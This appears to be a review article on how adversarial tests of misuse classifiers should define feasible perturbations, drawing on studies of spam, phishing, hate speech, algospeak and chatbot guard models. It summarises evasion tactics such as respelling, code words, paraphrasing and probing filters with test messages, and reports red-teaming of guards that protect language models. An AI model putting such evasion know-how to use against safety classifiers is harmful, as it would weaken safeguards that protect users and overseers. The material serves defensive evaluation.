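# Feasible perturbations in adversarial tests of misuse classifiers for text and structured data

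## Misuse classifiers and altered inputs

A misuse classifier is a model that decides whether an input or output is harmful under a stated policy. Spam filters are the most familiar kind. Banks use similar models to check card payments, social networks to check posts, and AI companies to check requests to chatbots. Anyone whose content gets blocked has a reason to change it until it passes, and the people who maintain classifiers make similar changes to find weaknesses before someone else does. But an altered input that gets past a classifier shows a real weakness only if someone could have submitted it and it would still do for them what the original would have done. Any change to an original input is called a perturbation, and one that meets both conditions is a feasible perturbation.

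### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most misuse classifiers have two parts: a model that computes a score, and a threshold that turns the score into a decision. Suppose a spam filter scores messages from 0 to 1 and sends anything scoring 0.80 or higher to the junk folder. It blocks the message "Congratulations! You have won a 500-dollar gift card. Reply YES by Friday to claim your prize," which scores 0.96. If that message had scored 0.79, it would have reached the inbox, a case of missed harm (a false negative). If a genuine notice from a shop scores 0.85, it goes to the junk folder, which is a false alarm (a false positive). Raising the threshold tends to reduce false alarms but increase missed harm, and lowering it tends to do the reverse. No threshold removes both errors unless the model scores every harmful input above every harmless one.

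*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), which looks for formal guarantees on classifiers that protect language models, uses two rules for choosing the threshold. One maximises the share of harmful inputs caught plus the share of harmless inputs let through. The other sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example, so that the classifier catches all of them. This second rule covers only the known examples, and attackers try to produce new ones.

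Other teams set the false-alarm rate first and accept the detection rate that results. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set each threshold so that the classifier flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless chatbot prompts. At the AI company Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report a system that flags 0.05% of production traffic. Its predecessor flagged 0.38%, which they say limited its use. On a service with ten million exchanges a day, the newer system would flag 5,000 instead of 38,000. Even when Karne loosened the thresholds to flag 10% of the harmless prompts, the text classifiers still missed more than a third of 344 harmful requests that the chatbot refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly.

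Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute and stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*. Google has also trained a language model on such mail, and its *Email scams surge over the holiday* reports that the model blocks 20% more spam than before. TechRadar relays Google's claim that its tools removed 8.3 billion ads in 2025 and caught over 99% of those that broke its policies before anyone saw them. All of these figures are Google's own, and the percentage of spam caught depends on how much got through, which is hard to observe.

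A guard model is a misuse classifier that screens the requests sent to a language model or the answers it gives. Guards differ in how they receive the policy. Meta's Llama Guard 4 answers only "safe" or "unsafe", while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard can take the operator's policy in its prompt. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on hardware for language models, compared both with its own guard. On one of the paper's false-alarm measures, that guard flagged 9.8% of items, less than half the rate of a Qwen3Guard model that detected harm about equally well. The guard's developers ran this comparison themselves, but it shows why a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Guards also differ in what they read. The system of Cunningham and colleagues judges an answer together with the request that prompted it. Its first stage is a classifier that uses little compute and checks everything, and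 its second is a larger-compute classifier that examines only what the first finds suspicious. A much higher false-alarm rate is acceptable in the first stage because that stage refuses nothing by itself.

### Who alters inputs, and since when

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, describes how spammers misspelled the words that filters looked for and added words typical of legitimate email. In 2005 spammers began to put their text inside attached images. Filter makers responded with signatures of known images and software that extracts text from images. Spammers then added noise to the images, and developers built classifiers to recognize such images by their appearance. Defenders who only react to attacks remain exposed to those nobody has tried yet, so Biggio and Roli recommend that designers simulate attacks on their own system before it goes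 live. Anthropic's testers, for instance, spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past the guard described above. None found an attack that drew out answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's.

Real attackers can use much cruder methods. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST, the US standards institute (2025), describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to fool it by cropping, masking or blurring images. These changes did not require a mathematical search for the best alteration. A hundred samples from one product are thin evidence, but they are a reason not to assume that common attacks resemble the most sophisticated published ones.

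The research literature also started with spam. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could fool a linear classifier, which in effect adds up a weight for each word, without making the email much harder to read. The subject became famous a decade later, when Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs too slightly for people to notice and a deep neural network misidentified the objects in them. Many later papers date the whole field from that result, which Biggio and Roli treat as the main misconception about its history. NIST traces evasion further back, to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. The research on pictures nevertheless gave the field its first widely used rule for which alterations count.

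### Why the image standard does not carry over to text

Write the original picture as $x$, a long list of pixel values, and the alteration as $\eta$, so that the altered picture is $x' = x + \eta$. A common rule is

$$\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

which says that no single pixel may change by more than a small amount $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, the two pictures look alike to a person, and the correct label of one must be the correct label of the other. A single inequality thus takes care of the label, and of the viewer's suspicion as well.

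Text has no such $\epsilon$. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, attribute the difficulty to three differences between images and text. Pixel values are continuous, but letters and words are discrete, so nothing lies a tenth of the way from "cat" to "car". Readers notice a changed letter far more easily than viewers notice a changed pixel. A small edit to text, such as deleting "not", can also reverse its meaning. Some attacks convert each word into a vector and add a small $\eta$ to the vector, but the result usually doesn't correspond to any word. Attacks on malware detectors face the same problem, because altered measurements of a program may not correspond to any real program.

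Counting character edits does not reliably measure how much a text's meaning has changed. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. It is 1 between "this offer is now valid" and "this offer is not valid", which have opposite meanings, but 5 between the near-synonyms "film" and "movie".

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) observes that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. A reader who compares them can see a change in wording, but may not see a substituted look-alike character. A Latin and a Cyrillic letter, for example, may appear identical on a screen although the computer stores different codes for them. GlockApps' *Gmail's Biggest Security Update*, a vendor's blog post and so a weak source, reports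 that one of Gmail's text classifiers detects such substitutions, along with typos and special characters.

### A goal and a list of constraints

In place of the single inequality, Morris and colleagues put a goal and a list of constraints. Let $F$ be the classifier, $x$ a seed input (an original that $F$ labels correctly) and $x'$ an altered version of it. The goal function $G(F, x')$ is true when the attack has obtained the output it was after. Each constraint $C_i(x, x')$ is true when the alteration respects one stated limit. The altered input succeeds only if all of them hold:

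$$G(F, x') \;\wedge\; C_1(x, x') \;\wedge\; \dots \;\wedge\; C_n(x, x').$$

For a misuse classifier, the goal is that $F$ passes $x'$, which an evaluator can check with one query. The constraints are harder to check because each compares two texts and some need a human judge.

Morris and colleagues sort the constraints into four categories and illustrate each with an altered version of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates it. Semantics constraints require the text to keep its meaning, so "a winter's day" fails. Grammaticality constraints rule out "Shall I compares thee". Overlap constraints limit how much the characters may differ, which excludes a version with scrambled letters that ends in "5umm3r's day". Non-suspicion constraints require the text to appear unmodified. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and is tolerable grammar, but a reader who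 knows the period will suspect tampering.

Not every attacker has to satisfy all four constraints. A student who hands in a plagiarised paper needs it to be grammatical. People who download a pirated PDF may know that it has been altered and not mind, as long as the content is there. The categories build on an earlier scheme by Gilmer and colleagues, which sorts attackers by what they are free to do to an input. How strictly an evaluator applies the constraints greatly affects the result. In tests by Morris and colleagues, the success rate of a well-known synonym attack fell by more than 70 percentage points under tighter limits.

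### Access, queries and the success rate

A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and permitted actions. NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, where the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, from black-box attacks, where the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for example when the attacker knows the model's design but not its parameters. White-box tests estimate the worst case, while black-box tests are closer to an outsider's position. Biggio and Roli point out that even an outsider knows something about the target. For example, anyone attacking a malware detector knows at least that it examines programs and has some idea of which changes could affect it.

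Black-box access can be score-based, where the attacker sees the classifier's confidence, or decision-only, where the attacker sees just pass or block. The difference is large in practice, because an attacker who sees the score fall from 0.96 to 0.91 knows that a change helped, but one who sees only two blocks in a row learns almost nothing.

Attackers make up for poor information with more tries, so a test should also state its query budget, the number of times the attack may query the classifier. According to NIST, recent black-box techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. The number of queries also depends on the search method. Under identical constraints, one search in the experiments of Morris and colleagues averaged about 27 queries and succeeded on 10.6% of inputs, while another averaged about 4,430 and succeeded on 12.0%. A laboratory test that allows unlimited queries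 does not show whether a spammer could send a mail provider thousands of variants of one message without drawing attention.

The main figure reported is usually the attack success rate, the share of seed inputs for which the attack finds a version that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a filter catches 900 of 1,000 spam messages, and an attack then finds a passing version of 450 of those 900. The attack success rate is 50% (450 of 900), while the filter's detection rate under attack is 45%, since it still catches 450 of the original 1,000. If reviewers find that only 90 of the 450 passing versions are feasible and still harmful, the valid success rate is 10% (90 of 900).

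The term "attack success rate" has a looser meaning for attacks on language models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the fraction of attacks judged successful, and argues that its precise meaning differs between studies and sometimes within one. Repeated attempts are one cause. An attack that works 5% of the time on a single attempt will work at least once in 20 independent attempts about 64% of the time, and a paper could report either number as the attack success rate. The two numbers measure different quantities, so they should not be compared directly. Chouldechova and colleagues accept a comparison only where the underlying quantities are comparable, which depends on the threat model, and where the judge of success measures what the study claims to measure.

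### One message, three alterations

The table illustrates the definitions with three altered versions of the prize notice from the beginning. The scores are made up. The filter reads the whole email, including the address line, and its blocking threshold is 0.80.

| Version | What the filter receives | Score | What the recipient gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed input | "Congratulations! You have won a 500-dollar gift card. Reply YES by Friday to claim your prize." | 0.96 | Nothing; the filter blocks it |
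| Reworded | "Good news: a 500-dollar gift card is waiting for you. Reply YES by Friday and it is yours." | 0.62 | The same offer |
| Word-swapped | "Compliments! You have defeated a 500-dollar talent ticket. Reply YES by Friday to assert your trophy." | 0.41 | A puzzle |
| Unaddressed | The seed text, word for word, with the recipient's address deleted | 0.74 | Nothing; the server has nowhere to send it |

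All three alterations meet the goal of scoring below 0.80, but only the reworded version is an evasion. Anyone could type and send it, it tells the recipient about the same fictitious prize, and it is still spam under any sensible policy.

The word-swapped version replaces words with dictionary synonyms regardless of context, such as "talent" for "gift" and "defeat" for "win". A recipient may work out that the message asks for a reply, but probably not why, and the payload, the part the spammer needs to deliver, is gone. The filter may have been right to pass it. An attack program that stopped at either this version or the unaddressed one would still record a success. For this seed input, the attack success rate would be 100% and the valid success rate zero.

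The unaddressed version satisfies all four linguistic constraints because the wording of the message is unchanged. To exclude it, an evaluator has to add a non-linguistic constraint, based on how email works, that a mail server could deliver $x'$.

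## How the attacker's purpose sets the limits

An undeliverable email is useless to any attacker, but most other constraints depend on what the attacker wants and who will read the altered version. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes five action spaces, which are sets of inputs that an attacker is free to submit. Morris and colleagues later built on this scheme.

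### Five action spaces

The first of the two questions behind the scheme is who chooses the starting point. In a typical academic test, the evaluator draws a seed input at random from a dataset, and the attack program has to get that item past the classifier. Some real attackers are also tied to one item, such as a person who wants to post a specific photograph, but a spammer can usually write another advertisement when a filter blocks one.

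The limits also depend on what a human has to accept about the result. Rules range from requiring that a person who compares the original and altered versions find no difference to ignoring human opinion entirely.

| Action space | Starting point | What the result must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given to the attacker | A human cannot detect any change from the original | No compelling case found |
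| Content-preserving perturbation | Given to the attacker | The particular content survives, however visible the changes | A pirated stream of one boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Free | A human takes it for a real input | A disguise that must get past guards as well as a face-recognition camera |
| Content-constrained input | Free | It carries the payload | Spam that delivers an advertisement, or malware that still runs |
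| Unconstrained input | Free | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks the owner's face |

For text, it matters a good deal whether an attacker must preserve a message's content or only carry a payload. Earlier work on spam distinguished spammers who want one particular message to arrive from those who would accept any. If the prize notice from the previous section offered a free phone instead of a gift card, it would fail a test for preserved meaning but still suit a spammer who only wants replies. Tests that start from a fixed seed can therefore understate what such an attacker can do.

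Some attackers don't need to alter anything. If a filter misses 1% of spam, a spammer who sends 1,000 different unaltered advertisements can expect about ten to get through. Gilmer and colleagues call this a test set attack. Every defence in their survey was vulnerable to it, because each made some errors on ordinary data. Many of the defences increased that error rate, which made the attack easier.

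Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need an indistinguishable perturbation, and found no compelling example. A subtle change may make an attack easier to deny or keep it from being noticed for longer, but an attacker who can't manage one can still try an obvious change. Well over fifty papers on defences had nevertheless assumed small changes to a randomly drawn input. To see how much depended on that assumption, Gilmer and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits that nobody had yet broken under the small-change rule. When they altered only the background of each picture, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the picture often worked too, after a median of six queries.

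Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a review of attacks on image classifiers, report that studies used to assume indistinguishable or content-preserving changes but have recently come to also allow non-suspicious and content-constrained inputs. They define each action space through an imagined observer, with the abilities of a person or an existing detection system, who tries to tell attacks from ordinary inputs. The idea also applies to text, where two readers of the same message can differ greatly in what they notice and what they object to.

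### Who reads the altered version

A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid, and a classifier checks for streams that match the copyrighted one. The pirate can crop the picture, add a wide border or film a television screen. Viewers will put up with these changes as long as they can follow the fight. Gilmer and colleagues describe these viewers as colluding with the attacker.

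Readers of text can also collude with the writer. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, mentions communities that promote eating disorders, where some users resort to complex respellings. Members of such a group may recognise a spelling that means nothing to anyone else. An outside evaluator might decide that the post had lost its meaning and wrongly reject a version that its intended readers understand.

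An abusive post has at least two sorts of reader, the target and bystanders. The target has to understand the insult but doesn't have to be deceived, and a respelled insult can hurt as much as a correctly spelled one. If the aim is public humiliation, bystanders have to understand it too, so the attacker can't use a code that only a few people know. The nearest example in Gilmer and colleagues is an attacker who uploads a compromising picture to harass the person in it. The picture must clearly show that person, and the viewer is a neutral third party. Bystanders can report an abusive post, which limits how long it stays up, but they would presumably report it for the abuse rather than the spelling, so hiding the alteration would gain the attacker little.

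A phishing email is different because it has to deceive its reader. It needs a link or form that works, so it is content-constrained, and it must also look like a genuine message from the bank or shop it imitates, so it has to be a non-suspicious input as well. The scheme lists these as separate cases, but a phisher has to satisfy both. Even so, the recipient never sees the seed input. An altered phishing email can differ from the original in every sentence, provided that the new version looks genuine too. (A harmful request to a chatbot needs no human reader at all, only a model that can work out what it asks for.)

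How much alteration readers can follow depends on what they already know. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, study this for algospeak, the respellings and code words people use to avoid automatic moderation on social media. They use the linguist Herbert Clark's distinction between addressees, whom a speaker wants to reach, and bystanders. In algospeak, the classifier is the bystander. More alteration makes both the classifier and the addressees more likely to miss the meaning, and the writer hopes the classifier will miss it first.

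To test this, Fillies and colleagues took 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and altered each with seven methods at five levels, the highest changing about half the sentence, which gave 700 items. They then tested language models on detecting the misinformation and, separately, on restoring the altered words. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, flagged over 80% of the sentences with respelled words at the highest level. Code words were more effective against it, and half the sentences escaped detection with an average of 2.7 code words each. But when a sentence contained just one code word, the model restored the original word only 40% of the time. A reader who guesses no better than that would lose most of the meaning before the sentence got past the model. Real readers may do better, especially in a group that already shares the code. The sample is also small, with only 20 sentences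 on one subject.

### The argument against imperceptibility

In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (2022), Chen, Gao and colleagues look at text attacks from the attacker's side. Most papers on such attacks claimed to reveal security problems, they observe, yet tested on tasks with no attacker in them, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. The papers also required changes to be small or hard to notice. Chen and colleagues think that this requirement is wrong for security, and their argument rests on four premises:

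1. The attacker has two aims, to get past the detection system and to convey the harmful content.
2. The attacker has decision-only access.
3. Queries and computing time cost something, so an attack that needs hundreds of queries per message is unlikely in practice.
4. Anyone can be an attacker, and most people who post hate speech know nothing about language processing.

The conclusion about imperceptibility comes from the first premise. If the attacker wants only to pass the filter and be understood, the number of changes doesn't matter as long as the harmful content survives. The other premises mainly support recommendations to test with decision-only access, count queries, and include methods that need no expertise. They also bear somewhat on imperceptibility, because attack programs usually enforce it with dictionaries or language models that a casual attacker wouldn't have, and every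 extra restriction leaves fewer versions to try.

Chen and colleagues rank the attacker's goals, with primary goals taking priority over secondary ones when they conflict. The primary goals are to fool the detector, preserve the harmful meaning and limit queries and computation. The secondary goals are to make few edits and keep the text well written. An evaluator would measure the secondary goals by edit distance, added grammar errors and perplexity, which is higher the less probable the text is under a language model.

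The conclusion follows from the first premise only if readers who notice the alteration still react as the attacker wants. That is true of the boxing fans and mostly true of the abusive post, but doubtful for the phishing email.

### An experiment on five security tasks

Chen and colleagues tested their view on ten datasets covering misinformation, disinformation (mostly fake reviews), toxic posts, spam and leaks of sensitive information. They named the collection Advbench, which is unrelated to AdvBench, a later and better-known set of harmful requests to language models. They attacked BERT-base, a language model from 2018, after fine-tuning it on each dataset. It labelled between 92.1% and 99.7% of unaltered texts correctly. The results are now historical and do not estimate how current classifiers would do.

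Their own attack, meant to imitate ordinary users, made simple spelling changes and added words. They compared it with published attacks in a setting where the attacker sees only the classifier's decisions. TextFooler swaps words for near-synonyms, BERT-Attack uses a language model to propose replacement words, and DeepWordBug changes characters. For the toxic posts, three people rated how well each altered version kept its abusive meaning, from 0 (lost) to 2 (fully kept).

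| Method | Success on hate speech (HSOL) | Queries on HSOL | Abusive meaning kept, toxic posts (0–2) | Success on fake reviews (CGFake) | Success on spam (SpamAssassin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple heuristics | 72.4% | 18.5 | 1.98 | 97.2% | 1.1% |
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78.5 | 0.87 | 18.2% | 0.2% |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139.1 | 0.35 | 94.6% | 2.2% |
| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | 85.4% | 21.7 | 1.03 | 68.8% | 0.0% |

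The heuristic method had the highest success rate on four of the ten datasets, and BERT-Attack had the highest on five. But BERT-Attack's altered posts were mostly no longer abusive, so much of its success would not count toward a valid success rate. DeepWordBug beat the heuristics on HSOL, a collection of tweets, but its changes lost more of the meaning. The scores for meaning are averages, so they can't be converted into a valid success rate. A score near 1 could mean that half the posts kept their meaning and half lost it, or that all of them had become ambiguous.

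The spam results show that crude tricks don't beat every filter. No method had a success rate above 2.2% on SpamAssassin, and the one that reached that rate averaged more than 4,300 queries. Chen and colleagues attribute such failures to decision-only access and the classifier's high accuracy on these tasks. Text length may also have contributed. The heuristic method stayed below 8% on all four datasets whose texts averaged 300 words or more, and reached at least 38% on the six with shorter texts. The tasks differed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

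Human judges agreed that the heuristic versions of the HSOL hate speech tweets were still abusive, but most were too long to post on Twitter. The original tweets averaged 14 words, and the altered versions differed from them by an average of about 1,083 character edits. Edit distance can't exceed the length of the longer text, so the typical altered tweet must have been around a thousand characters or longer. Twitter's limit for ordinary posts in 2022 was 280. The edit distance was about the same on a dataset of Wikipedia comments, where long comments are normal and the method succeeded 64.2% of the time. Shorter additions might have worked on the tweets as well, but the 72.4% success rate doesn't show whether they would have.

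Chen and colleagues also tried a defence that detects replaced words by their rarity. On HSOL, it restored 85% of the altered texts that had fooled the classifier when TextFooler made the changes, but only 13% when the heuristic attack made them. Testing the defence only against synonym swaps would have greatly overstated how well it handles the kinds of changes ordinary users make.

### Messages that have to look natural

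Some attackers care about appearance, since a fake review won't help sell a product if shoppers can see that it is fake. Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news get more of the response the attacker wants if they are fluent and look natural. They say they meant only to lower the priority of such qualities where the goals conflict.

The concession affects more of their results than they acknowledge. Their heuristic method had its highest success rate, 97.2%, on computer-generated fake reviews, where the reader has to believe the text. Human judges gave it 1.78 out of 2 for disinformation, but they were asked whether the altered review kept its fraudulent character, and a review can remain fake while becoming unconvincing. Appearing honest is one of the primary goals in this task, and neither the success rate nor the score for meaning measures it.

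Phishing has the same problem, and here there is some evidence from readers. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), Yuan, Hao and colleagues showed screenshots of web pages to 470 people, who recognised 85% of phishing pages with added typos and 51% of unaltered phishing pages. Other changes, such as a new background image, made no significant difference. The participants knew they were looking for phishing, so people in everyday life would probably catch fewer.

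Phishers have to avoid changes that look suspicious, but they can still make many visible ones. Chen and colleagues are right that imperceptibility is unnecessary, even for phishing, but their fixed ranking of goals suits abusive posts better than scams. An evaluator would do better to ask, for each task, what the reader must do for the attack to succeed, and to make avoiding changes that prevent it a primary constraint.

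### What real attackers do

The argument also depends on facts about attackers, which are harder to find. Some of the most direct recent evidence comes from Roblox, a gaming platform with many underage users. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues recorded about two million chat messages from four games in 2024 and 2025. The platform's filter had masked parts of some 88,000 of them. The researchers also read 12,612 messages from 94 users whom the filter had caught before. These users respelled words, adopted code words, spread a statement over several messages and sent test messages to find out what the filter would let through. When one wording failed, they tried another, as Chen and colleagues assumed ordinary attackers do.

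The study can't show how common each tactic is among all abusers. Kaushik and Hasan selected people whom the filter had already caught, so their sample excludes anyone skilled or lucky enough never to trigger it. The premise of decision-only access also doesn't fully hold, because Roblox masks the offending words and displays the rest of the message, so anyone who sees the masked version learns which words to change.

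Facebook gives attackers much less information. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), which has a co-author who worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, describes four layers of defence against spam. The system looks for automated behaviour, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual patterns of activity, and finally for forbidden content. The first layer also stops programs that send many queries in a short time. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get different responses at different times, so the spammer usually lacks even decision-only access to the content classifier. A laboratory attack that beats only that classifier has overcome just the last of the four layers.

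The gradients in the title are the calculations that white-box attacks use to find the most effective change to an input. Apruzzese and colleagues also carried out the study of phishing pages that NIST cites, and its details support the view that attackers prefer methods that take little effort. Among the 100 evasive pages, 25 restyled the company's name, 23 blurred its logo, 20 cropped images and 16 left out the company's name. Some pages combined several of these changes. The team concluded that the attackers probably hadn't used gradient calculations, but conceded that they couldn't be certain without asking them. The sample included only pages the detector was uncertain about, so any page that fooled it completely would have been left out.

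Later work supports this but adds little independent evidence. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) tested detectors on 451,000 real phishing sites, and an analysis of the failures again found relatively simple strategies. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, states that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients for evasion, but the claim comes from earlier work by Apruzzese and others. Attackers who don't compute gradients may still search systematically. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers one who tries random changes and keeps whichever works best.

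Real attackers also need time and skill, which query counts don't measure. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 contest in which participants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team, which used the fewest, consisted of two specialists who relied on detailed knowledge of web pages. They made their last submission on day 42, partly because they had waited to see how the others fared. The team with 608 queries was one person, who finished on day 12. The team with 9,982 had automated the work and probably spent little effort on it. A spammer who isn't limited to a few hundred queries might well prefer the automated approach.

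Attackers' lack of expertise is now a weaker reason to rule out paraphrasing. In 2022 Chen and colleagues considered attacks that paraphrase whole sentences unlikely in practice, because they need a paraphrasing model. Anyone with access to a chatbot now has one, so a spammer can fluently reword the prize notice with about as little effort as misspelling it. Fillies and colleagues note that malicious actors already use language models for phishing and misinformation.

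## What must stay the same in a text

A spammer who asks a chatbot to reword a blocked message will usually get back something readable, but an evaluator must then decide whether the new text is still the same attack. Many attack programs require the meaning to stay the same. Morris and colleagues explain that this is mainly to keep the correct label the same. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues found that few of the attacks they reviewed took care to preserve the correct output. Even a text that keeps both its meaning and its label may no longer do what the attacker needs.

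### Meaning, label and payload

Semantic preservation holds between a seed input $x$ and an altered text $x'$ when a competent reader who sees both agrees that they mean the same thing. Morris and colleagues ask judges to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agree that the changes preserve the meaning, and require an average of at least 4.

Validity is about the correct label. Let $h_P(x, c)$ be the correct label of text $x$ under policy $P$ in context $c$, which includes who sends the text and to whom. The alteration is valid if

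$$h_P(x', c) = h_P(x, c).$$

The seed input in a test of a misuse classifier is harmful, so the altered version has to be harmful too.

An altered text $x'$ preserves the payload when its intended reader can still learn, feel or do what the attacker needs, so preservation depends on the reader as well as the text.

Morris and colleagues give an example of an edit that can change a text's correct label without changing its meaning. If a classifier sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, replacing "why" with the synonym "wherefore" may move a passage into the other class, in which case the classifier's answer should change too.

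An edit can also keep the payload while changing the correct label. For example, a shop advertising on a website that bans medical claims might change "This tea cures colds. Order today" to "This tea is lovely when you have a cold. Order today." The new advertisement may sell just as much tea, but it complies with the policy. A classifier that allows it has made no mistake, so moderators who still want to block it need a different policy.

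If a tester swaps two digits of the phone number that a spam message asks people to call, a judge who skims both versions will probably say that they mean the same. The altered message is still spam, but nobody who calls will reach the spammer.

### When rewording removes the property being classified

Detectors of machine-written text face the same difficulty as in the "wherefore" case. They classify a text by who or what wrote it, and a paraphrase can change the authorship without changing the meaning. In *A Ship of Theseus*, Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) studied how this affects test results. They trained classifiers to tell apart human writing and the output of six language models, then had four programs paraphrase the test texts up to three times in a row.

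The best classifier on the original texts, a fine-tuned BERT, had an average F1 score of 0.77. (F1 combines missed and false identifications, and 1 is perfect.) After one paraphrase by ChatGPT, the score fell to 0.33 if the original author still counted as the correct answer. But perhaps ChatGPT should count as the author of a text it has rewritten. On news articles, the score fell from 0.72 to 0.26 with the original author as the correct answer, but only to 0.65 with ChatGPT as the correct answer. Researchers who paraphrase texts to attack detectors assume that the author stays the same, while those who paraphrase to build collections of machine-written text assume that it changes. Tripto and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on the task.

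The two keys differ less often for a detector that only separates human from machine text. If one language model writes an essay and another rewords it, the result is still machine-written, and a detector that labels it human is wrong. The correct label is unclear when a language model rewords a person's essay, or when a student puts a chatbot's answer into their own words.

Light editing raises the same question. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, tested twelve detectors on 14,700 texts that AI tools had polished to different degrees, and found that the detectors often flagged minimally polished texts. Whether those flags were false alarms depends on the rule in force. If a reviewer for a scientific conference writes a review and has a chatbot polish it, the reviewer breaks a ban on language models but complies with a policy that permits polishing. In *Policies Permitting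 LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), the detector Pangram caught 92.8% of violations of a complete ban even after a tool had reworded the reviews to seem more human, counting its "mixed" verdict as a detection. Under the more permissive policy, the same rewording slightly increased Pangram's false alarms on polished human reviews. *MixDetect* (2026) proposes to measure, word by word, how much AI editing a text contains, but someone still has to decide how much to allow.

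### Small edits that change the label

Changing a few words can make a harmful text harmless in hate speech. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a test built around such changes. Its 3,728 short texts draw on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. They fall into 29 categories, of which eighteen contain hateful texts and eleven contain harmless texts that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants" beside "I hate immigrants".

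The table gives the share of texts that two commercial classifiers labelled correctly: Google Jigsaw's Perspective, tested in December 2020, and Two Hat's SiftNinja, tested a month later.

| Kind of text | Correct label | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred of a group | Hateful | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Praise of a group | Not hateful | 54.0% | 100.0% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | Not hateful | 3.8% | 96.2% |
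| Counter-speech that quotes an insult to condemn it | Not hateful | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed for itself | Not hateful | 28.4% | 18.5% |

SiftNinja did well on most of the harmless texts only because it passed nearly everything, including 91% of the hateful ones. Perspective caught 89.5% of the hateful texts but mislabelled more than half of the harmless ones.

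An attack program that can add words around a seed input could easily turn an insult into a condemnation of that insult. A good classifier would correctly allow the new text, but the program would count this as a successful attack. The fewer words the program changed, the more convincing this result would look.

Later classifiers make some of the same mistakes. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that they still blocked too much counter-speech and too many reclaimed slurs. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, attribute part of the problem to models failing to distinguish using words from mentioning them. GPT-4, a 2023 model, wrongly labelled 8.9% of replies to hate speech as hateful and 10.2% of replies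 to misinformation as misinformation. Across both kinds of reply, it misclassified 15.8% of those where it had failed to identify a mention and 4.5% of those where it had identified one.

Quotation marks alone don't determine the label. Someone can repeat an insult to its target while pretending to report it, and the target still has to read it. TikTok's rules, as Gligorić and colleagues cite them, exempt counter-speech only if it is not itself harassing, so a judge has to consider the whole post. Reclaimed slurs are also hard to test across languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) leaves them out because most of its ten languages have no direct equivalents.

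HateCheck draws on a more general method that Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had proposed. A contrast set is a sample of texts close to an original $x$, each with its correct label $y'$:

$$C(x) \subseteq \{(x', y') : d(x, x') < \epsilon\}.$$

The function $d$ stands for some measure of distance, but in practice experts decide what is close, and they usually choose edits that change the correct label. Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of this, because an attacker tries to change the classifier's decision without changing the correct label.

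A classifier is consistent on a contrast set only if it gets every member right. One that flags any mention of immigrants will flag both "I hate immigrants" and "I love immigrants", so it is 50% accurate on that pair but not consistent. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and estimate that one person can make about a thousand good examples in a week. They advise writing the edits without looking at a model's answers, because the set would otherwise reflect that one model's weaknesses. A failure on a contrast set reveals a fault, but a pass doesn't prove the classifier has none, since nobody can label every text near the original.

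Developers of guard models now use similar pairs. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes classifiers trained on them and discusses XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with risky-looking words.

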